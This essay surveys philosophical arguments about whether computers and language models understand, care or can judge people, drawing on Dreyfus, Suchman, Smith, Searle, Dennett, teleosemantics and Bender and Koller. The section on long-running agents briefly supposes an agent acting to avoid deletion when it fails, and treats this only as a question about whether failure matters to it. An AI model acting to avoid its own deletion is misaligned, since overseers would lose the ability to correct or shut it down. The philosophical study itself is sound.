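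In 1998 Dreyfus warned that experts who have to assess isolated factors and justify their conclusions lose their expertise. If so, the two pages the bail judge writes may be a poor guide to how she decided, and a court that confined her to what she could write down would get worse decisions. Dreyfus did not want people to obey experts without question, and suggested that experts could challenge each other's interpretations of a case. But a defendant who wants to appeal needs something more definite. People who defend human judges for their intuition can't also assume that the judges' stated reasons protect the defendant.

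### Breakdowns and promises

Terry Winograd came to similar conclusions after writing one of the best-known programs of the period. His SHRDLU, from around 1970, answered questions and obeyed typed commands about toy blocks on a simulated table. He later lost faith in this kind of artificial intelligence and taught Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. He wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) with Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile.

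Winograd and Flores emphasized Heidegger's account of breakdowns, the moments when smooth activity stops. A carpenter notices her hammer as an object with properties only when the head works loose, or when she reaches for it and it isn't there. The properties she notices depend on what she was trying to do, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Winograd and Flores inferred that the programs of their time could cope only with breakdowns their designers had anticipated.

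They gave a comic example in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and another says yes. When the first can't find it, the second explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true, and it might even be useful to someone worried about damp, but a person who asks this in a kitchen usually wants something to drink.

They also argued that people take on commitments when they speak. If a colleague says she will bring the papers on Friday, others can rely on her, complain if she doesn't and trust her less next time. Even a plain statement gives the speaker a duty to back it up. In their view, a computer can pass on the commitments of the people who build or use it, but it can't commit itself to anything. The judge commits the court when she says "release", but the same word printed by the program commits nobody until a person or institution adopts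 it.

This describes the present situation well, but it doesn't show that the situation can't change. Promising is a social practice, and people already let companies take part in it. Companies sign contracts and pay damages even though they have no feelings, and a legal system could treat a program the same way. A critic could reply that a company has owners who lose money when it breaks a contract, and that a machine with nothing to lose can't be bound by a promise. That reply shifts the objection from language to whether anything matters to the machine.

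### What the photocopier could detect

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, studied the same problem by filming people trying to use a photocopier. She published the study in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), and *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021) reprints a 1986 talk about it. The designers intended the copier's computer to be an expert on how to use the copier. A screen displayed a set of instructions ending in an action that the machine could detect, such as pressing a button or taking paper out of a tray, and that action brought up the next display. The designers had assumed that everything a user does follows a plan, so the system inferred the user's goal from her answers to a few opening questions, selected the procedure for reaching it, and treated whatever she did next as a step in that procedure.

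Suchman asked pairs of people who had never used the copier to make copies together, so that they would have to talk about what they were doing. She then arranged the transcripts in four columns. The first two separated what the users said and did that the machine could not detect from the few actions that it could. The other two recorded what the machine displayed and the designers' reasons for it.

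Most of what helped Suchman follow the users was undetectable to the machine. They read instructions aloud, asked each other what these meant and said what they thought the copier was doing. The machine could detect only button presses and movements of paper, which she compared to seeing the users "through a pin-hole". If a pair pressed the expected button for the wrong reason, the system treated this as progress and moved on. In the 1987 book, Suchman called this a garden path. Two people in conversation would often catch such a misunderstanding within a sentence or two. She noted Weizenbaum's similar point that he had designed ELIZA to conceal its failures to understand, whereas a program meant to converse properly would have to reveal them.

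Suchman's broader claim was that people use a plan while they act, rather like a map, and that it does not control what they do as a program would. A canoeist above a stretch of rapids may decide to keep left until she is past two large rocks, but once she is in the rapids she responds to the current. In 2021 Suchman explained that even when everything goes according to plan, carrying it out takes abilities that the plan does not specify. Some readers had taken her to be making only the weaker claim that people improvise when their plans fail.

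Suchman (2026) restated her position in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, published that October in a journal named after Weizenbaum. She argues that the important differences between people and machines have persisted through large changes in technology. People work out together, as they go along, how to make themselves understood in an open-ended world they share, and she holds that their capacities for doing so are "irreducible to their translation into digital input". She adds that she does not want to belittle what computers can do, and wants to draw attention to the people and economic interests responsible for the consequences.

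Machines can now receive much more information about their users than the photocopier could, however. A language model receives its users' words, which were Suchman's richest evidence of what the photocopier's users were trying to do, and a system with a camera and a microphone could take in much of the rest. It can also say that it hasn't understood, and ask. If the photocopier couldn't join in because it had too little information, better sensors should help. Suchman's 2026 claim is stronger, because it implies that taking part differs from receiving any amount of information. When two people discover that they have misunderstood each other, each changes what she is doing and expects the other to stick to the new understanding. Language models do something that at least resembles this, so anyone who denies that it is the same thing has to explain what is missing.

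### Whether computers "give a damn"

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He thought that even understanding a story requires the reader to care about what sort of person she is. Suppose a man in a story betrays a friend to keep his job and then can't sleep. On Haugeland's view, a reader who could never feel guilty would not understand why he lies awake, even if she could predict that he would.

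The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle makes the same complaint about current chatbots. Interviewed in *Fostering Relationships Despite the Prevalence of Technology* (McDiarmid, 2026), she says that no one can have a relationship with a chatbot because it "doesn't care" what happens to a person who walks away from even the most intimate conversation.

Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked in both philosophy and computer science, developed Haugeland's remark into a theory in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do reckoning. Haugeland had traced the computational view of thought to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "Reasoning is but reckoning". Smith disagreed with Hobbes. He thought a machine can be extraordinarily good at reckoning, which operates on representations, without being capable of judgment. In his account, judgment requires more than weighing what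 matters in a case, because whoever does the weighing must also be committed to getting the world right and to acting responsibly in it.

One of Smith's conditions is that a system that judges must be directed at the world and not only at its own representations of it. It has to recognize that the two can differ, so that it doesn't confuse a defendant's absence from court with a record of that absence in his file. It needs a sense of what is possible, so that it doubts a file that places him in two courtrooms at once. Something must also be at stake for it, so that it will give up a convenient description of the case rather than get the case wrong.

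Smith did not think a system must have a human body to meet these conditions, and he did not rule out that machines might one day meet them. But he argued that nothing in the artificial intelligence of his time, including neural networks, came close. He feared that people would give reckoning systems tasks that require judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would stop expecting anything better from each other.

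Some of Smith's conditions are partly testable. A tester can give a program contradictory files and see whether it questions them or invents a story in which both are true. Caring is much harder to test for. One clerk may double-check every file because she dreads jailing the wrong man, and another because the rules require it. If they are equally thorough, the checked files would not show which one cared, or whether a program that checked just as well cared.

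### What became of Dreyfus's predictions

Dreyfus tied the claim about caring to claims about performance. He held that because computers aren't involved in a world, they would fail at particular tasks, many of which they have since managed. In 1972 he called further progress "unlikely" towards a machine that could type out whatever people said to it, which phones now do routinely. He thought the outlook for a robot that could play ping-pong was "not very promising". In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against human players, beating all the beginners but losing to all the advanced players.

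In 1998 he doubted that people would ever be able to talk to computers in ordinary language, at least with the techniques of the time. He quoted Winograd and Flores, who expected users of such programs to end up learning a fixed set of idioms that worked. Gleick (2026), in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours talking with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and showed it a novel he was writing. Dawkins found the reply so subtle and sensitive that he told Claude it must be conscious. Gleick thinks Dawkins has let himself be seduced. The impression of being understood is no better as evidence here than it was with ELIZA, although Dawkins didn't have to learn a fixed set of idioms to talk with Claude.

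Dreyfus's opponents made predictions that were no better than his. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Dreyfus was right that programmers would not achieve this by writing down facts and rules. The 1998 article also grants that conversation with computers is "not in principle impossible", and the techniques later changed.

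Even so, the success of language models is a serious problem for his argument that only a being with concerns can tell what is relevant without getting lost in rules. Given the racing form and the obituary page, a current language model can usually explain why the death of the jockey's mother might matter and why his cousin's new job doesn't. This may mean that the model has concerns of its own, or that judging relevance never required them.

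A likelier explanation starts from Dreyfus's own observation that a decision tree, which may look like a neutral way to classify objects, depends on its programmer's sense of what matters, because the programmer had to choose which question comes first. Developers train language models on text by people who wrote about jockeys, mothers and grief because they cared about these things. What these writers thought worth mentioning together affects which words follow which, and so what the model learns. The model may therefore rely on other people's concerns without having any of its own.

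Durt (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld*, defends a position of this kind. The lifeworld, a term from Heidegger's teacher Edmund Husserl, is the everyday world as people experience it. Durt argues that artificial intelligence is more than a tool because, unlike conventional technology such as a nuclear power plant, it responds to what things mean to people, but he denies that it has experiences or understanding. A self-driving car has to act in ways that make sense to the people around it, such as stopping at a stop sign, but its way of recognizing the sign may be nothing like theirs.

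If Durt is right, a program could handle most bail cases well without caring about anybody. It would be more likely to make mistakes about things people haven't written much about. For example, a defendant may have missed court because of a funeral duty that members of his small community take for granted and rarely explain to outsiders. But a judge from outside the community might misjudge that case too.

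### Whether the regress reaches learned networks

The regress argument does not seem to apply to neural networks, because it concerns rules that someone has to interpret before applying them. "A death in the family counts against a jockey" is such a rule, since it leaves open who counts as family and how much weight the death should get. A network's rules are instructions to multiply numbers and add up the results, and no fact about Smith could make it unclear how to follow them. Training on many examples has changed how the network responds, rather than giving it a rule about bereavement to look up. This is closer to what Dreyfus said about the experienced driver than to what he said about computers.

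Dreyfus partly accepted this. In 1972 he assumed that people could in principle build an intelligent machine from components sufficiently like a human being's, and he argued against digital computers that follow explicit programs. In 1988 the brothers described Frank Rosenblatt's early research on neural networks as once again "a live option". Rosenblatt had wanted to use the computer to model a brain, while his rivals wanted it to hold a description of the world.

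Even with this exemption, Dreyfus was partly wrong, because today's networks run on digital computers, and he claimed in 1972 that a computer must take in every piece of information "explicitly or not at all". Every number in a network is definite, but no single number has to stand for the effect of grief on a jockey. Grief can still affect what the network predicts, even though no programmer wrote a statement about it. Dreyfus seems to have inferred that because the arithmetic is explicit, any knowledge in the computer must be explicit too.

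Dreyfus had a better objection to networks, which was that any set of examples can be generalized in many ways. Suppose a network learns from old bail files in which all the defendants with good excuses also had lawyers who typed their letters. It might learn to favor good excuses or typed letters, and the files alone do not determine which. Dreyfus thought a network would reliably generalize as people do only if it shared their needs and desires and had a body that could be harmed.

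The objection is fair, because networks do pick up accidental patterns of this kind. But developers can often correct a particular pattern by adding more varied examples, such as files with handwritten letters, without giving the network a body. Whether this works in general is an empirical question, but the success of language models trained mostly on text suggests that it works much more often than Dreyfus expected.

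### Robots and long-running agents

Unlike a language model, a robot moves about and bumps into things, but Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that sensors and motors are not enough to give it its own involvement in the world. The sensors turn light and pressure into voltages and then into numbers, the program does arithmetic on the numbers, and the motors turn the results into movement. Because the program deals only with numbers, they consider it as cut off from the world as the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows rules for handling symbols he doesn't understand.

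If the objection rests only on the conversion of light into something else, it also applies to people, whose eyes turn light into nerve impulses. Nobody concludes from this that people are cut off from what they see. But Bishop and Nasuto also argue that a physical process counts as a computation only if somebody interprets it as one, and that consciousness depends on how metabolism organizes a living thing. They leave open that engineers might one day build an artificial system with the right kind of organization. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so events can be good or bad for it in a fairly clear sense, which is close to what Haugeland and Smith meant by having something at stake.

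Dreyfus also criticized the robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT from the mid-1980s, which reacted directly to their surroundings instead of consulting an internal description of them. This approach seems close to Heidegger's thinking, but Dreyfus (2007) argued in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that such work needed to become more Heideggerian. In his view, Brooks's robots responded to fixed features of a room, and nothing in the room could take on a new importance for them.

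Agents that act over long periods are a harder case. Language models can now work for hours on a task such as finding a fault in a large program, keeping notes and changing their approach when they run into obstacles. Dreyfus's point about utility functions doesn't fit them well. An agent doesn't have to stop at set intervals to consult a table, because its instructions can stay in its input and influence every word it produces. It can also recover from some breakdowns its designers didn't foresee. If being involved means having a goal that shapes everything one does, such an agent is involved in its task.

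Failure isn't bad for the agent in any obvious way. If it doesn't find the fault, the person who needed the repair loses a day. An engineer could try to give the agent a stake by deleting it whenever it fails, or by building a robot that has to earn its electricity. Whether this would be enough depends on whether deletion would be bad for the agent or just something it acts to prevent, as a thermostat acts to prevent a cold room. Observing its behavior wouldn't settle the question, because it could avoid deletion in the same way in either case.

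Someone who argues that computers shouldn't make certain decisions because they don't care about people has to show that a defendant is owed a decision by someone who cares what happens to him, even if a program would decide just as well. Many defendants would probably want that. But some judges get through a long morning of bail hearings without caring much about anybody, and a defendant can't have a ruling overturned merely because the judge was bored.

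## The opposing view that calculation can produce meaning

Each neuron in a judge's brain receives signals from other neurons and fires when their combined effect is strong enough. No single neuron understands English, but the judge does, so a system can understand a language even though none of its parts do.

People who think calculation can produce meaning usually begin with an argument about levels of description. If someone objects that a language model only multiplies numbers, they reply that a brain only passes signals between cells. Both statements are correct at one level, but neither settles what is true of the system at another. For example, a chess computer that is switching electrical charges on and off may also be attacking its opponent's queen. An engineer could describe every charge without explaining why the opponent then moved the queen.

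In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call a recent version of the mistake the redescription fallacy. It is the inference that because developers train a language model to predict the next token, the model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. They argue that developers also train the models for other purposes, and that the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but people do much more than reproduce.

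The argument from levels removes an objection, but it is not evidence that any particular machine means anything. A payroll program also has levels, because it both switches electrical charges and calculates wages, yet nobody thinks it understands what a wage is. A critic can accept the argument and still ask what sort of organization turns signals or sums into meaning.

### Functionalism

Functionalists answer that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything with the right organization could have that state. Similarly, a mousetrap can be made of wood, steel or plastic, and it counts as a mousetrap because it catches mice. Hilary Putnam and other philosophers developed functionalism in the 1960s, partly by comparing minds with computers.

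The judge believes that the defendant was at his mother's deathbed. His explanation caused this belief, and a letter from the hospital would strengthen it. Combined with her view that nobody should go to jail for such an absence, the belief leads her to release him. If his mother walked into the courtroom, the judge would be astonished and would stop believing him. A functionalist says that any state with this pattern of causes and effects is the belief that he was at the deathbed, so a machine with an internal state that fitted the same pattern would have the same belief, even if that state consisted of numbers.

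This is a demanding standard, and ELIZA, which discarded nearly everything a user typed, fails it. Most functionalists also require more than good conversation. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. It would talk as well as a person, but without anything like a person's internal organization. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally machines of this kind, because they produce text absent from their training data and can memorize only a limited amount of it.

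Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, writes that nobody has produced a generally accepted argument that some essential part of cognition is beyond computation, with consciousness as a possible exception. He concludes that there is no scientific reason to think artificial intelligence cannot succeed. He may well be right that no such argument exists, but a critic can accept that and still doubt that computing a thought is the same as having it. A computer can compute how a hurricane will develop without producing any rain. If computing a thought is like computing a hurricane, a machine could reproduce every step of a judge's reasoning without thinking about the defendant.

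### Searle's Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle developed this possibility into the strongest objection to functionalism. *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responds to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is badly burned, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program answers no, although the story doesn't say. Searle objected to strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story. He had no objection to weak AI, his term for using such programs to study the mind.

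Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he follows the rulebook to choose which characters to send back, identifying them all only by their shapes. The people outside regard the sheets as a story with questions about it, and what he returns as answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

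Searle thought the program lacked intentionality, the philosopher's term for the way a thought is about something. The people outside the room read the answers as being about a hamburger, but to Searle they are just shapes. He wrote that his arguments did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and also applied to ELIZA. They would also apply to a language model, because Searle could do its arithmetic by hand, following instructions in English, and still learn no Chinese. This makes the objection very hard to answer by building a better program.

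According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the sheets of paper, and the whole system understands Chinese, just as the judge understands English although her neurons don't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

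McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, borrowed two names from Robert Louis Stevenson to explain why this did not convince him. He called the man who has memorized the rules Mr. Hyde, and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met. If someone asked about the hamburger in English, Hyde would have no idea what they meant, even though the answers in Chinese would be correct. This is roughly what we would expect if the man and the process were different subjects sharing one body, as in Stevenson's story.

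Searle found it incredible that a man and some "bits of paper" could together understand what the man alone did not. His critics later cited this remark in The New York Review of Books as a sign that he had "frankly misunderstood the systems reply". The remark also gives a misleading idea of the system's scale. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. The man, doing one multiplication a second without sleep, would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. Few people have reliable intuitions about what such a system would understand, so a reader's feeling that it obviously wouldn't understand Chinese is rather weak evidence. This doesn't mean that it would.

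The robot reply connects the computer's symbols to the world by having it control a robot with a camera and arms. Its symbol for a hamburger can then depend on whether there is a hamburger on the table. Searle first observed that anyone who makes this reply admits that the program alone is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more characters. His critics can answer as they did before, since no cell in the visual cortex knows that it is helping someone see a hamburger.

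Searle wrote in his abstract that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. He compared intentionality to biological processes such as lactation. A computer simulation of a cow gives no milk, however accurate it is, but a simulation of a pocket calculator does add. The argument remains unresolved because the two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like milk or more like addition, and imagining a man in a room does not help decide the question. Functionalists assume that understanding depends on how a system is organized. Searle denied this but could not say which of the brain's causal powers produce understanding.

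### The grounding problem

One way forward is to ask what connects a symbol to the thing it is about, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. A solution has to explain how a machine's symbols could mean something without people to interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells Harnad's example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word leads only to more words, so she never connects any of them to an actual horse or river.

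A language model has a similar problem, although it uses vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of the symbols older programs used. Its vector for "dog" is close to its vector for "puppy" because the two words occur in similar contexts, which is still a relation between words. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story about a very intelligent octopus. The octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It may keep the conversation going, but it has never encountered a coconut and doesn't know that any of the signals stands for one.

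Harnad's solution was to tie symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this cannot be the whole answer, because a camera gives a computer another array of numbers, which needs its own connection to the world. They imagine a model trained on recordings of everything that millions of people ever saw, heard and did. It would learn to predict the next few seconds of a recording much as a language model predicts the next token. Its representations of words would have rich links to its representations of sights and movements, but it would have no more direct contact with the things themselves than a language model has.

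### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals on which it acts sensibly. He argued that if this works reliably across a wide range of situations, the system really does have beliefs, in the only sense in which people have them, and that it is a mistake to look for an extra ingredient inside the machine. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its moves from its circuits or its program's code, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen. In one of Dennett's examples, the designer of a chess program remarks that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This is not written in any line of the program, but it is a true and useful description of how the program plays.

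Dennett's test requires more than the first impression behind the ELIZA effect, because the user's predictions have to keep coming true. A user who took ELIZA for a therapist would soon make wrong predictions about what it would remember. Predictions about language models hold up much better. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that people reliably and literally describe language models as answering questions, and that answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever therefore think there is good initial reason to credit the models with both. Millière and Buckner also report the opposing argument that a model's answers can change with the wording of a question, which one wouldn't expect if it had stable beliefs. This matters a great deal on Dennett's account, because each such change is a failed prediction.

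Harnad wanted meaning that does not depend on an interpreter, but Dennett's account seems to make it depend on one. Dennett replied that the patterns in a system's behavior are real whether or not anyone notices them. That is a fair reply, but Block's lookup machine would be as predictable as a person. Anyone who is sure that the machine understands nothing will want an account of meaning that includes its internal workings.

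### Inferential role

Other philosophers locate the meaning of a symbol in its use, especially in the inferences that people make with it. For example, anyone who accepts that it is cold and raining can conclude that it is raining. Someone who makes all the inferences of this kind has mastered the word "and", without needing to find something in the world that it stands for. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarize, extend this view to language models. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither clearly refers to anything. People show how such concepts are connected whenever they write, so a model can learn the connections from text.

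This account fits much of a court's vocabulary. Knowing what bail is mainly requires knowing what follows when a judge grants or refuses it, and a language model can make many of those inferences. The account is less convincing for "grief", because most people would think that someone who knew only what follows from grief was missing the most important part of its meaning.

Ordinary words for things and places also pose a problem for the theory. Suppose a model learns about a town from a text that says only which buildings are east or west of which others. The text would fit a mirror image of the town equally well if "east" meant west. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a network of words needs some further connection to the world to settle which things it describes. Millière and Buckner raise the separate difficulty that if a word's meaning depends on all its connections, two people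 who disagree about whether whales are fish may not mean the same thing by "fish". They also note that Block's version of the theory required connections to the senses and to behavior, and a model that takes in text and produces text does not obviously have either.

### What a state was selected to do

Teleosemantics is the view that a state means whatever it was selected to carry information about. In the usual example, flies cause a state in a frog's nervous system that makes the frog shoot out its tongue. A passing bee sometimes causes the same state. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken. Defenders of teleosemantics say the state means "fly" because it helped earlier frogs survive by catching flies. A frog that snaps at a bee has therefore made an error. The possibility of error matters because a state can represent something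 only if it can be wrong.

On this account, a state has meaning only if it carries information about something and selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire, but neither selection nor learning gave it that function, so it meets only the first condition. The selection does not have to be natural selection, so the account might apply to machines.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. The models get their information from training text written by people who have dealt with the world. People also learn about things through the words of others. Most have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because they have heard or read about it.

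The selection comes mainly from the later training on people's ratings of a model's answers. Some prompts are factual questions with one true answer, and the raters judge answers partly on whether they are true. The developers train a second model to predict the ratings, and they adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. The internal states that helped the language model give true answers survive the adjustment, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states thereby gain the function of carrying information about the world. When the model later gives a false answer, it has misrepresented something, as the frog did with the bee.

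The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), still concludes that neither images nor a body is required. In a Brains Blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough without the later training, for instance when a model learns the moves of a board game with strict rules.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) objects that fine-tuning directs a model's representations toward human beliefs instead of the world. If all the raters thought that the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, training would reward the model for saying so. This is a good objection, but a similar one applies to frogs. If most small dark moving things nearby were flies, snapping at any such thing would have served the frogs' ancestors as well as snapping only at flies, and philosophers still argue about whether the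 frog's state means a fly, food or a moving speck. Some training doesn't rely on raters' beliefs. For example, a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for claims about grief, so the objection is strongest for subjects like that, as Weizenbaum would have wanted.

Other critics think the whole approach leaves out the person who means something. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that only a speaker's intentions can settle which of several possible meanings her words have, and that language models have no intentions. When the judge says that a man was last seen near a bank, she knows whether she means a riverbank or a building. A functionalist will answer that an intention is also defined by what it does. If a model says it meant the riverbank, and everything it says afterward fits that, it has at least some of what an intention requires. So this objection assumes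 part of what the two sides dispute.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, replies to Coelho Mollo and Millière from a position closer to Dreyfus's. He thinks grounding is something living things achieve through a "concern-laden encounter with the world", and that even simple minds do this without representing anything. In his view, language coordinates with this encounter but cannot create it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can have states with content and still have no mind, consciousness or understanding of language, so they could be right about what a model's states represent while Cojocariu is right that living things have something more.

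Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their post, asked why their conditions would not also cover an ordinary industrial controller, since engineers also tune its internal states to guide successful behavior. Perhaps they do, in which case a thermostat's states are about temperature in a very thin sense. If so, meaning of this kind is common, and having it does not bring a computer much closer to being able to do a judge's work.

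Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a language model's training is so unlike human learning that its states may have partly or wholly "alien" content. For instance, a model might group missed court dates by a feature that predicts what people write about them but that people have no word for. Weizenbaum also called a computer's intelligence "alien". Even if calculation can produce meaning, he could still be right to worry about the grounds on which a machine decides.

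### McCarthy and Weizenbaum on understanding people

In April 1976, Weizenbaum wrote that a computer's different experience must make its intelligence alien to some human affairs. Two days later, McCarthy (1976) replied in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that people who can neither see nor hear still develop views of the world "surprisingly similar" to everyone else's. If such a large difference in experience doesn't prevent understanding, he saw no reason to think that a computer's different experience must.

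A woman who has been blind from birth can learn from other people that red is more like orange than like green, and she can talk meaningfully about red. Her example refutes a crude version of Weizenbaum's argument, in which any great difference in experience makes one mind alien to another. It also supports the idea that people can learn from each other what words mean.

But a person who is blind and deaf still has most of the experiences of a human life. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, lost her sight and hearing as a small child and learned what the word "water" meant when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. She already knew what it was to be thirsty, and she had a family who looked after her and a teacher who spent years with her. McCarthy's example shows that sight and hearing are not necessary for understanding people, but it gives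 little evidence about whether a computer, which has no bodily needs and no childhood, could understand them.

It would be more useful to know how much of human life someone can lack and still understand people. Current language models, which did not exist when McCarthy wrote in 1976, are an extreme case because they lack nearly all of it but are trained on more text than any person could read. Nobody doubts that Keller understood people, but people disagree about whether these models understand anything, so they don't settle the matter in McCarthy's favor.

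McCarthy proposed an oral debate at MIT, with "Is it impossible for a computer to understand humans?" as one of the questions. He complained that exchanging polemics drew attention to each man's verbal slips and away from the positions they had stated well. Weizenbaum had ended his letter by saying it was no wonder they talked past one another.

### What Weizenbaum's critics conceded

Some people who disliked Weizenbaum's book accepted more of this argument than McCarthy did. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) wrote down the points he thought were good after a short seminar with Weizenbaum. Kuipers, who worked at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, expected an "enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. He noted that social scientists can say how much common culture a professional must share with a client, and he thought the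 gulf would make a computer unsuitable as a psychiatrist or a judge.

Kuipers called this a technical judgment, not a moral one. He thought a court should reject the computer for the same reason it might reject a foreign judge who doesn't know the local customs. This fits Weizenbaum's claim that people should not now give computers such tasks, but it doesn't support a permanent ban, because cultural differences can narrow. The distinction between technical and moral grounds is also less sharp than Kuipers suggested. A court that knowingly appointed a judge who could not understand the defendants would wrong them, whatever made the judge unsuitable.

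Lederberg dismissed much of the book as statements of personal faith, but he found one "more persuasive kernel" in it. He agreed that the knowledge behind compassion and judgment requires the lifelong experience of being human, which he summed up as having shared love. He thought giving machines this experience was unlikely and undesirable, so many matters would remain uniquely human. He added that the people trusted for ethical leadership should be held to the same standard, which would make a judge who has never cared much about anybody as unsuitable as the computer.

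Buchanan granted only that Weizenbaum's book raised important questions. He reduced its argument to two premises, that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever no language can describe. Weizenbaum concluded that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require such understanding. Buchanan thought the first premise was less simple than it looked, because it is sometimes better to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. He therefore argued that even if computers never understand people, it remains an open question whether they could sometimes replace human decision makers in a morally acceptable way.

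### Understanding and fitness to judge

Conversely, a system could understand people and still be unfit to judge them. Suppose that functionalists are right and a program in the courtroom believes, exactly as the judge does, that the defendant was at his mother's deathbed. The defendant's ten-year-old daughter may believe it too, and she knows much better than the judge what the death meant to him. No court would let her decide whether he goes to jail. It also wouldn't let the alleged victim's brother decide, even if he had sat with his own dying mother the year before.

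The daughter has no legal training, and the brother has a personal interest in the result. A program might have neither problem, but a court would still have to find out how often it was wrong and who would answer for its mistakes. Rapaport makes a related point about Turing tests, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thinks whether a language model passes is irrelevant to the social and moral issues raised by taking its output at face value.

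Functionalism weakens one argument for a permanent ban. If a belief is a pattern of causes and effects, caring about someone may be one too. Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn would then apply to the machines of his time, but not necessarily to all machines.

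## What experiments on language models show about meaning

If a state's meaning depends on how a system is organized, as functionalists think, researchers can learn something about meaning by looking inside a language model. Their findings bear on one of the clearest objections to these models, that text alone cannot teach a machine what words mean.

### Bender and Koller's claim

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), each matching an expression e with a communicative intent i, which is what a speaker uses the expression to get across. For example, one pair matches "Open the window!" with a speaker's wish that someone would open a particular window. To understand an expression is to work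 out i from e. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of it would let anyone learn how expressions and intents are paired.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways and learns to imitate one of them. It handles small talk easily. When the other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because such replies have followed similar messages before. But when she asks how to use a couple of sticks to defend herself against a bear, Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail. They gave her question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

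Current language models give sensible advice about bears, so Bender and Koller's story, like Dreyfus's remarks on ping-pong, turned out to be a poor forecast of what such systems would be unable to do. But their main claim was about what a system can learn from a given kind of data, and a good answer about bears doesn't refute that by itself.

Bender and Koller's 2020 claim also covers less than people often suppose, because by "language model" they mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. They concede that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from exercises that mark how one sentence relates to another. They also concede that computer code might teach a system some of the meaning of a programming language, if the code includes tests that pair inputs with outputs and the system can recognize them as tests. Developers now train most models on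 people's ratings, on pictures and on code that a computer runs, so the argument applies to the first stage of these models' training and not to the finished products.

Emily Bender now takes a broader position. Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the models behind today's chatbots are more complex than ELIZA, but that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". In a 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she wrote that they do so "with neither understanding nor communicative intent". The argument about form can't establish this on its own, because it exempts several kinds of training that these models have had.

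Bender and Koller also cite research on how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers pick up words best when they and an adult are attending to the same thing. These findings are good evidence that children need to interact with other people to learn a language, but weaker evidence about a machine trained on more words than a child could hear in a thousand lifetimes, since the machine may learn in some other way.

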